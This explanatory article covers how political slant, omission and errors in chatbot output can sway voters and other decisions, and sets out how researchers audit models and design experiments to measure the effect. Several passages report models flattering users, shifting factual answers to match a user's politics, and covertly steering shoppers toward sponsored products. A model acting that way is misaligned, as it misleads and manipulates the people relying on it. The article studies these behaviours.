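# How biased AI output influences human decisions and spreads misinformation, and how these harms are studied

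## What biased output is and how it can lead to harm

A language model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes answers, summaries or suggestions on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models that people use in conversation. Much of what language models write is accurate and fair. Some of it favours one side, treats one group of people worse than another, or is wrong, and people act on it when they vote, hire, diagnose patients or share news. Political scientists, psychologists, physicians and computer scientists are trying to measure how often that happens and how much harm it does.

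Before the 2026 primary election in Los Angeles, a voter named Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026). Taylor, who describes herself as a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and Claude gave her voter guides and a description of each race. She wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than council member Nithya Raman.

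Whether that advice was biased depends on what one compares it with. Biased output is text that departs in a consistent direction from a stated baseline, and Taylor's case offers at least two baselines. The reply was built on progressive guides, so it leans left compared with an even balance between the candidates, but it did what she asked. A single reply can also lean by accident, so a researcher who suspected Claude of favouring the left would have to send the same request many times, send a matching request on behalf of a conservative, and check whether both voters got equally good help.

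The case also doesn't show that Claude changed Taylor's choice. Taylor might have chosen Bass anyway, after reading a newspaper or talking to a friend. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the output had been unbiased or absent. Nobody can observe it for a single voter, and researchers can only estimate it for groups.

### How a model comes to lean or err

Bias can first enter a model through its training text. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, and it learns patterns that help with this, including which opinions tend to go with which topics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of open-source models and sorted the texts by political leaning. Every dataset skewed towards left-leaning content. The stances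 in the data also correlated strongly with the stances in the models' output, in most cases before any later tuning. This suggests that the training data influences the models' stances, but establishing the cause would require retraining a model on rebalanced text and checking whether its political leaning changed.

The next stage of training uses human ratings. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the model is trained to produce answers more like the preferred ones. The ratings reflect people's tastes as well as their judgement, so if raters like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Companies also use later training to counter bias. Anthropic, for example, has stated that it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

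Many chatbots also search the web before they answer and write from the pages they find, so their answers can omit information that is missing online. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, as he spends hours working through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, and had much less on her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, who had less detailed material online. This imbalance can arise even if the model has no political preference. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish more material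 in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

The last source is the operator, the company or person who deploys the model and can add instructions that the user never sees. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) turned GPT-3.5, now an old model, into liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots just by adding text before each user's message. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. Researchers call this kind of lean instructed bias, meaning that somebody told or trained the model to take a side. Default bias is the lean a model shows as released, without such instruction.

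Outsiders usually cannot tell these sources apart. AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose which sources to draw on, as Johns Hopkins University researcher Rafael Batista told NPR.

### The forms that bias takes

Slant, meaning bias towards one side of a political or social question, is the form of biased output that gets the most public attention. Another form is unequal treatment of groups, which need not be political. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a change in the model's response that depends solely on the social group mentioned in the request. For example, a model treats men and women unequally if it rates a CV higher under a man's name than it rates an otherwise identical CV under a woman's.

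Framing is harder to catch because it presents the same facts in a more positive or negative light, or with a different emphasis. A summary can describe a rent law as protecting 40,000 tenants or as costing landlords $90 million, and both may be correct. Omission works similarly. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the organisation States United put common voter questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in early 2026. The testers found no verifiable factual error in 402 responses, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time when asked who was running for governor. A voter who assumes such a list is complete ends up with a false belief, even though every name on it is correct. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering. Incomplete lists become slanted when the same sort of candidate is missing each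 time.

A text can be biased even if every sentence in it is true, and it can be false without favoring a side. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), the chatbot Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, one day late. That error would be as likely to keep a Republican from voting as a Democrat. It counts as misinformation, which covers false or misleading claims whether or not anyone means to deceive. Of the answers to the audit's generic English prompts, only 6% were inaccurate, while another 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete or unclear.

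Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions because its direction changes with the user. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". A sycophantic model may lean left for a progressive and right for a conservative, and an auditor who averages over both will find no slant. Batista worries that users become more confident in what they already thought without learning much about the world. Answers may also differ between users for other reasons. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that a team of researchers, including the MIT political scientist Adam Berinsky, is collecting such answers and thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

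### From output to harm

Between a biased sentence and a damaged person or election lie several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Output. The model writes something that leans or errs. Researchers show this by putting many questions to it and comparing the answers with a baseline.
2. Exposure. People see that output. Surveys and usage records bear on this, though a survey of who uses chatbots does not reveal which answers they got.
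3. Belief. Those who see it think differently afterwards, or hold their old view more firmly. Here a comparison with similar people who did not see it becomes unavoidable.
4. Decision or sharing. The changed belief leads to an act: a vote, a hiring choice, a diagnosis, a repeated claim. Researchers have to record what people do, since many a changed opinion never leads to anything.
5. Harm. The act leaves someone worse off than in the counterfactual, by a standard that the researcher has to state and defend. Moving from Raman to Bass is not a harm in itself. Missing the election over a wrong date is.

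Exposure to AI output is fairly well measured. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024; 42% use them to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news. More people, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which they see without opening a chatbot. The use of chatbots for news is similar abroad. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents to its international survey use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source.

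Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October 2026. Of these users, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). About 3% of adults (40% of the 8%) were therefore asking a chatbot for help with the choice itself. Some of them got a balanced answer, and some who got a slanted one would have voted that way anyway, so the share whose vote a slanted answer changed must be smaller than 3%. Surveys of this kind can't measure how much smaller, but even a small share could matter in a close race.

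Proving that output is biased therefore establishes only the first of the five links between output and harm. The chain can break at any of the other four, and sometimes the net effect is a benefit. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that around one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for information at the 2024 general election. Its researchers tested the effect of such use and found that it improved people's knowledge of political issues roughly as much as using a search engine did. An average gain in knowledge can hide the influence of a slanted answer on one issue, but the result is still a reason not to infer from a list of chatbot errors that the public is misinformed.

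NPR's testers found in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Whether the remaining quarter amounts to a harm depends in part on what voters would have found, and believed, by searching on their own. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, points out in the article that traditional search tools were never perfectly neutral either.

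### What an experiment adds

Comparing chatbot users with non-users does not show what effect chatbots have, because the two groups differ to begin with. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest, and that people on the far left and far right use them more than average. If users held stronger opinions than non-users, chatbots might not be the cause.

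A randomised experiment removes this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Suppose researchers recruit 400 people with no view on a local housing measure and randomly assign 200 of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to favour it. The other 200, the control group, talk to a neutral chatbot. The researchers then compare the two groups to measure the effect of the biased output. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from accidental differences, so the control group can stand in for the counterfactual.

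Afterwards 104 people in the slanted group support the measure, or 52%, against 84 in the control group, or 42%. The difference is 10 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. (Calling it "10%" invites confusion, because 52 is about 24% more than 42.)

Chance might still have put a few more natural supporters in one group. A confidence interval shows how uncertain this makes the estimated effect. For two groups of 200, the standard error, or the typical size of a difference due to chance, is √(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200), or about 5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result, here from 0.3 to 19.7 points. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. This interval barely excludes zero, so the slanted chatbot probably had an effect,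 but it could be trivial or very large. With 1,600 people and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 15 points.

Surveys have the same limitation. Pew's margin of error was 1.5 points for its full October sample of 5,273 adults and 5.7 points for the 427 who used chatbots for election information. Pew's estimate that 40% of those users wanted help choosing a candidate could therefore reflect a true share from about 34% to 46%.

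Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to one of their three chatbots, with the neutral one as the control. Participants gave their opinions on little-known topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no measurable effect beyond that. If the researchers had tested only the liberal chatbot, they would have attributed the shift to its bias, even though the neutral chatbot also produced it.

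David Rand, who studies AI and political persuasion at Cornell University, thinks conversations with AI models persuade people because the models make factual claims and give clear explanations. Researchers test this idea by counting the checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation, which they call information density.

### Earlier work on machine advice and search rankings

Researchers studied bad machine advice well before chatbots existed. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students who had only their instruments. Some also followed the aid's wrong directions even though their instruments contradicted them. This tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence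 shows it is wrong is called automation bias.

Medical researchers adopted the idea too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which clinicians read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. The review treats these results only as signals, because they come from single studies or weaker designs. It also covers a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised breast-cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. AI advice can therefore help on average and still mislead people when it is wrong.

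Research on political bias in AI output draws more on studies of search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments in which undecided voters read about candidates through a mock search engine. Every group could open the same web pages, but the order differed, with pages favourable to one candidate or the other at the top. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, often without participants noticing the bias. People using a search engine can still scroll down to the lower-ranked pages, whereas a chatbot combines selection, order and wording in a single answer, so readers don't see what it leaves out.

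## Measuring the bias in what a model writes

Researchers measure bias in a model's output with an audit, in which they send the model test requests and score its answers against a baseline. Most audits need no human participants, so they cost much less than experiments.

### The steps of an audit

Measuring bias starts with choosing a baseline to compare the output with. For a summary, this can be the source text, such as the reviews behind a product-review summary. For a factual claim, it is the established record. Political opinions have no agreed baseline, and Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BiasLab* that without an outside standard, a researcher can show only that a model has a preference, not that it is biased. For example, favouring women over men as managers conflicts with the principle of equal employment, but favouring remote work over office work breaks no comparable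 rule.

Next the researcher writes the prompts, or requests, for the model. Guey and colleagues tested ten models on six workplace topics in 12 languages, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which group or option they favour. On leadership, a pair might be "Women are better managers than men" and "Men are better managers than women". The model has to choose one of four answers, from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2), and a refusal or an evasive reply counts as 0. The researchers then reverse the sign of the score for the second statement, so a positive number always means a preference for women.

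Suppose one model agrees with the first statement (+1) and strongly disagrees with the second (−2, reversed to +2). Its average is +1.5. Another model agrees with every statement, so it scores +1 on the first and −1 on the second after the reversal, for an average of 0. If the researchers had used only the first statement, both models would have scored +1 and looked equally biased.

The third step is to repeat the requests, since models choose their words partly by chance. If a model recommends a party in 6 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 30% to 90%. With 60 of 100 runs, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. A setting called temperature controls how random the word choices are. Guey and colleagues set it to 0, which makes answers to the same request nearly identical, so repeating the same wording would have added little information. They instead randomly varied the instructions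 around each statement over 30 runs.

The answers then have to be scored. Guey and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to score 43,200 answers and had a second model rescore 600 of them. The two models agreed on the direction of the answer 99% of the time. The researchers also found that their software had recorded some answers expressing disagreement in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral. They corrected this error, which affected 4.9% of the answers.

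Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, because they may share a bias. The audit *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. Anyone who uses a model to score political text should therefore have people score a sample of it too.

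The last step is to report the result. An average alone can't distinguish a model that agrees half the time and disagrees half the time from one that refuses every question, since both average 0. Guey and colleagues therefore also report the share of neutral answers. All ten models they tested preferred female managers, older workers and remote work. The same models might not rate a woman's CV above a man's, because judging a general statement is a different task from judging an applicant. A researcher could test this by swapping the name on a CV, but only hiring records could show whether employers' choices changed.

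### Questionnaires, and extremes that cancel out

Researchers often audit a model for political slant by asking it survey questions and placing its answers on a scale from left to right. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, May 2025) used this method to compare 31 models with three groups of Americans. The models voted on 495 bills from the 2023–24 Congress, decided 59 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 voters. The prompts told each model to pretend to be a legislator, a justice or a voter.

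Where the models fell politically depended on the comparison group. Compared with legislators, the models fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale. On a second scale, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Compared with ordinary voters, most models resembled people who call themselves strong Democrats.

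A model's overall position could also hide strong leanings on single issues. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. The arithmetic is easy to follow with two invented models, scored from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative):

| | Healthcare | Immigration | Gun control | Policing | Average | Variance |
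|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| Model B | −2 | −2 | +2 | +1 | −0.25 | 3.19 |

Both models have the same slightly liberal average, but their variances differ. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and for model B it is (1.75² + 1.75² + 2.25² + 1.25²)/4, or 3.19. Model B gives a strongly conservative answer on gun control and a strongly liberal one on immigration, so an experimenter who expected it to move people slightly to the left on every issue would be wrong about half of them.

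Aldahoul and colleagues also calculated the variance of each voter's and model's answers, coding each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal). The median voter had a variance of around 0.8, and strong partisans averaged 0.6, about the same as the typical model. But with only two possible values, the variance always equals 1 minus the square of the average, so it adds no information beyond the average. A variance of 0.8 means that about 72% of the answers fell on one side. A voter with mild views on everything still has to choose "support" or "oppose", and can end up with the same variance as a voter with fierce views in both directions. The results for each issue are better evidence that opposing positions cancel out.

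Questionnaires have other limits. A model's answer can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options, and few people ask a chatbot to say in one word whether it supports or opposes a bill. The figures in this comparison also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, which are well behind those in use in late 2026.

### Ratings by users

In a study published on 8 May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had models answer political questions in ordinary prose and let the public judge the slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models head to head on 30 topics, making 180,126 evaluations.

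Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's.

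One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an answer that favored abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides. Respondents generally found such answers less biased and of higher quality.

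The ranking of companies soon changed. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, describes a new round of ratings with the major models available in late summer 2025. Respondents now rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-slanted, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant.

The large number of ratings makes the averages precise for these 30 topics, but other topics could produce different results. Ratings also measure only what readers perceive. Readers can't mark an answer down for omitting an important argument they don't know about, and they may call a true statement slanted if they reject it. When OpenAI responded to the study, the researchers replied in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they were assessing how users perceive the models, not the companies' motives.

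Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead used their own models to grade political bias. Hall objects that a model may fail to detect a bias it shares, and that models' grades often differ from Americans' grades. The public also has little reason to trust a company that grades its own work.

### Voting advice for invented voters

To audit voting advice, researchers describe invented voters to a model and record which party it recommends. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues did this for Denmark's general election, with data from February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. They based the voters on real candidates' answers to an online candidate test. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance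 disproportionately often, and some never made the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice.

Brandl and colleagues also gave the models the candidate test, and all of them scored at the centre or to the left of it. That result alone would not have predicted that they would recommend Liberal Alliance, a party of the right. Bias in advice is also hard to measure because how often a fair adviser should recommend each party depends on the voters. If 30% of the invented voters hold a party's views, a fair adviser should recommend that party to about 30% of all the voters.

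In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran a larger audit of this kind during the last week of Japan's lower-house campaign, from 2 to 8 February 2026. Each invented voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and nearly all also had an opinion on one of 12 issues. The researchers used every combination of these traits, so each opinion appeared equally often among men and women, and among urban and rural voters. They sent 36,300 requests to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web.

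The voter's opinion had by far the largest effect on which party a model recommended. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The voter's gender changed the chance of a recommendation for the governing Liberal Democratic Party by at most 7 points. For voters with no stated opinion, four of the five models recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time, so an audit that left out voters' opinions would have missed the pattern.

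Recommending a left-wing party to a left-wing voter is not necessarily bias, but it is suspicious that the models kept choosing the Communists. On every issue where the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, takes the same one. On relations with China, the Communists had declared themselves neutral, while the Social Democrats wanted closer ties. Yet when a voter called for dialogue with China, GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists.

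Refusals can also distort such an audit. GPT-5 Mini refused to name a party in 20% of all cases, but in 38% of those where the voter wanted to limit foreign workers. Throwing out the refusals would have hidden that some voters got less help than others.

### Looking for the cause of a bias

Models from three companies made the same choice, and Miyazaki and Hall point to a shared cause, the websites that the models could read. The Communist Party keeps its site and its newspaper, Akahata, fully open, while major Japanese news outlets block AI systems. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most frequent type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. The researchers also asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations 100 times, and some models labelled some party pages as news.

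This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a link in an answer doesn't prove that the page caused the recommendation. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet produced the largest shifts towards the Communists.

A better test changes only the suspected cause. On 11 March 2026 Miyazaki and Hall repeated the requests with web search switched on and then off. If the models favoured the Communists because of what they found while searching, the effect should shrink without search. It shrank substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok.

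The researchers then tested newer and more powerful models on 17 March. In GPT-5.4, left-leaning opinions raised recommendations for the Communists by 56 points with search and 60 without. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 43 and 42. These estimates are rough, because each condition had only 100 voters, just four with no stated opinion. Even so, live search is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase in these models.

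The Communist Party's open website may still have contributed earlier, if its pages entered the training data, but the study didn't test that. A researcher could isolate the website's role in search by leaving search on and removing only the party's pages from the results.

### Slant that adapts to the user

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers change once the conversation reveals the user's politics, which asking one question in a new chat would not show. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play the user. In January and February 2026, it played five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each character argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in three tones, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. The characters made their views clear without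 naming their ideology.

At the end of each session, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o model, gave a clear "no" to the extreme conservatives in about 60–70% of sessions and to centrists and liberals in over 85%. In the remaining sessions, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before stating that investigations had found no evidence. The question was identical every time, so the gap must come from the earlier conversation. ChatGPT told almost everyone that vaccines do not do more harm than good.

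The chatbots also moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations, according to the March 2026 summary of *AI Pandering*. Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users had shifted instead, and found that they mostly held their positions. But these users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, which makes it easier for a chatbot to adapt to them. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary use.

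Some chatbots also carry information from one chat to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) created two political personas and a neutral one to study how ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions (standing requests the user writes) change its answers. An auditor measuring default bias should clear both before every run, while one measuring adaptation should fill them deliberately and compare the answers.

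### What counts as neutral

People disagree about whether such adaptation is a fault. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections. The researchers see a trade-off between responding to what a user wants and staying neutral. Cen, who discussed the study with Fortune, suggested that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape the conversation from there.

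Researchers use at least four standards of neutrality, even for a single answer to a stranger. One is equal space for both sides. The Washington Post applied something close to it in a test that Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* covered on 24 June 2026. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes that the Post limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for a second side, so the same models might look more balanced at their usual length.

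Equal space is a poor test of bias when one side is plainly wrong. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. A chatbot that gives vaccine sceptics half its answer would pass a test of equal space but mislead its readers.

Using expert consensus as the standard for neutrality avoids this problem on factual questions. By that standard, ChatGPT's refusal to say that vaccines do more harm than good is neutral, though it favours one side of a public argument. But experts can't settle whether the state should execute murderers, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

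On questions of value, researchers can compare a model's answers with the public's views. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with the average American and found that their values differed. The median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, is a similar baseline. Both baselines vary over time and from place to place, so the same answers can be left-wing in Texas and moderate in Copenhagen. Both also count a model as biased if it agrees with a minority that is right.

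Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measure bias by users' perceptions, which has the advantage of letting the people who use the models decide what counts as biased. Hall accepts that this standard can conflict with accuracy, and that a model that always takes a middle position may favour the status quo.

Grok's apparent slant can depend heavily on the standard used to judge it. American raters judged it the most left-slanted major model in late summer 2025. In the Post's June 2026 test, it gave one-sided left-leaning answers half as often as GPT-5.5. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that a Financial Times analysis compared chatbots with tens of thousands of survey answers and found that Grok nudges users towards the centre-right. These tests also used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so the choice of standard can't explain all of the disagreement.

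In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Manhattan Institute, 2025), David Rozado combined four methods into one index to try to offset the weaknesses of each. An index can do this, but if the methods disagree because they use different standards, the combined number hides the disagreement, so readers also need the separate results.

Hall proposes that models lay out the main perspectives when a question turns on values and state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming. An auditor could use the same rule to sort questions before collecting any answers. For example, whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020 is a factual question, while whether voters should have to show identification is mostly a question of values. Many political questions mix the two, and auditors who sort them differently will reach different verdicts on the same model.

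## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of bias

The findings of an experiment on biased output depend on the source of the bias, what the control group reads and what the researchers record. Their reliability depends largely on how many people take part and how many finish.

### Default or instructed bias

A researcher can study the bias a model shows by default or instruct the model to take a side. Default bias is the right choice for estimating what happens to users now. But it is often mild and differs between topics, so its effect may be small and take many participants to detect. Instructed bias shows what could happen if a company, a party or a government slanted a model. It also gives the researcher more control, because the same model can argue for a policy with one group of participants and against it with another, as Fisher and colleagues did with their liberal and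 conservative chatbots.

Shops have an obvious motive to instruct a model to steer customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored and didn't tell the participants. People whom the chatbot tried to persuade to take sponsored books chose them almost three times as often as people who used the search engine. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, their quality can't explain the difference. Finding out how often shops steer customers like this would require an audit of the chatbots they use.

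An audit can also measure how often a model's ordinary answers are as biased as those it gives when instructed to be biased. If only 3% are, an effect found with the instructed answers applies to those 3%.

### What the control group reads

In the invented housing example, 52% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot supported the measure, against 42% of those who talked to a neutral one. Suppose the researchers had added three more control groups:

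| Control group | Support | Effect of the slanted chatbot | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 38% | 14 points | Does talking to this chatbot change opinions? |
| Neutral chatbot | 42% | 10 points | How much does the slant add? |
| Search engine | 45% | 7 points | What changes if people ask this chatbot instead of searching? |
| Human-written leaflet | 50% | 2 points | Does the chatbot persuade better than a campaigner? |

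The slanted chatbot is the same in every row, but its measured effect ranges from 2 to 14 points depending on the comparison group. Only the comparison with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the bias. The comparison with the group that reads nothing gives the effect of the whole conversation, including facts that any fair account would mention. With both groups, the researchers can split the 14 points into 4 for discussing the measure with a chatbot at all and 10 for the slant.

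A neutral chatbot is a good control only if it matches the slanted one in everything except slant. If it refuses to discuss the topic or writes half as much, the comparison mixes the effect of slant with the effect of getting less information. Researchers should therefore compare the two versions' length, factual claims and refusals before recruiting participants.

Search engines and human-written texts are useful comparisons for practical questions about replacing one source with another. The search engine in Salvi and colleagues' study is a realistic alternative because a shopper without a chatbot would probably use one. Salvi and colleagues also chose the sponsored books at random, so people who ignored all promotion would pick one about 20% of the time, which provides a baseline without an extra group.

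### What to record

A stated opinion is the easiest outcome to record, and it can reveal small changes. Experiments with slanted writing assistants, for instance, ask people for their views after they finish writing. But moving a slider from 50 to 55 commits a person to nothing, and they may still vote as before. A choice between two candidates or products is closer to a real decision, though people may choose carelessly if nothing depends on it.

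Researchers can attach real consequences to participants' choices. For example, they can give each participant $10, ask what they would pay for several products, and then carry out one of these purchases, drawn at random. Anyone who exaggerates risks paying more than the product is worth to them. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study also had a reason to choose carefully, because they received the book they picked.

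Field experiments record what people do in ordinary life. Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes one with 152,634 users of a shopping platform over nine months. It compared review summaries that covered good and bad points, summaries with only good points, and no summary. Such a study needs a company's cooperation, and the researchers see only the behaviour the company records. For political opinions, researchers can instead contact participants again some weeks later to see whether a shift lasted, but some people won't reply.

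### How many people to recruit

Suppose participants rate their support for the housing measure from 0 to 100, and the researchers want to detect a shift of 5 points. The number they need depends on how much people differ from one another, which the standard deviation measures. With a standard deviation of 25, about two-thirds of the ratings typically lie within 25 points of the average. The number of people in each group is then

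n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392.

The standard error of the difference between two groups of 392 is 25 × √(2/392), or 1.79 points. The 95% interval excludes zero if the measured shift exceeds 1.96 × 1.79, or 3.5 points. If the true shift is 5 points, the measured shift will vary around 5 across studies and exceed 3.5 in 80% of them, because 3.5 is 0.84 standard errors below 5. This 80% is the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

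Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people, about 1,570 per group. Researchers can reduce the number needed by also asking for opinions before the conversation. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier ones account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the later ones, and about 140 people per group are enough to detect the larger shift. But the early question draws participants' attention to the topic.

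Studies that are too small miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 35 people per group, the standard error is about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval excludes zero only if the measured shift is at least about 12 points. If the true shift is 5 points, about one such study in eight will detect it, and its estimate will be more than twice the true shift.

### What can go wrong

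Participants who read a plainly partisan text and then answer a question on the same issue may guess what the researchers expect, and either give the answer they think is wanted or resist it. Researchers can hide the issue among several others and ask at the end what people thought the study was about. It also helps to give the control group a task that seems equally suspicious, so that guessing affects both groups alike.

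Dropout can create a false effect if it differs between groups. Suppose the slanted chatbot changes nobody's mind, and 84 of the 200 people in each group support the housing measure. In the slanted group, 40 opponents find the chatbot irritating and quit. The researchers count 84 supporters among the remaining 160 people, or 52.5%, against 42% in the control group, and report an effect of 10.5 percentage points. Counting the missing people as opponents would return the figure to 42%. Researchers should therefore report dropout for each group and check whether the result holds under unfavourable assumptions about those who left.

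Choosing the outcome after seeing the data is another way to find an effect that isn't there. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. To prevent this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome and the analysis. Salvi and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments.

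A company may also change or withdraw a model before the study is published, and then nobody can repeat the conversations with the same model. Researchers should save every prompt and answer, along with the model's exact version and settings. Open models reduce this risk because anyone can keep a copy.

Researchers may pick the most extreme examples of bias to make an effect easier to detect. This is a sound way to test whether such text can influence people, but it doesn't measure how much the model's ordinary output influences them.

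### A worked example: summaries of product reviews

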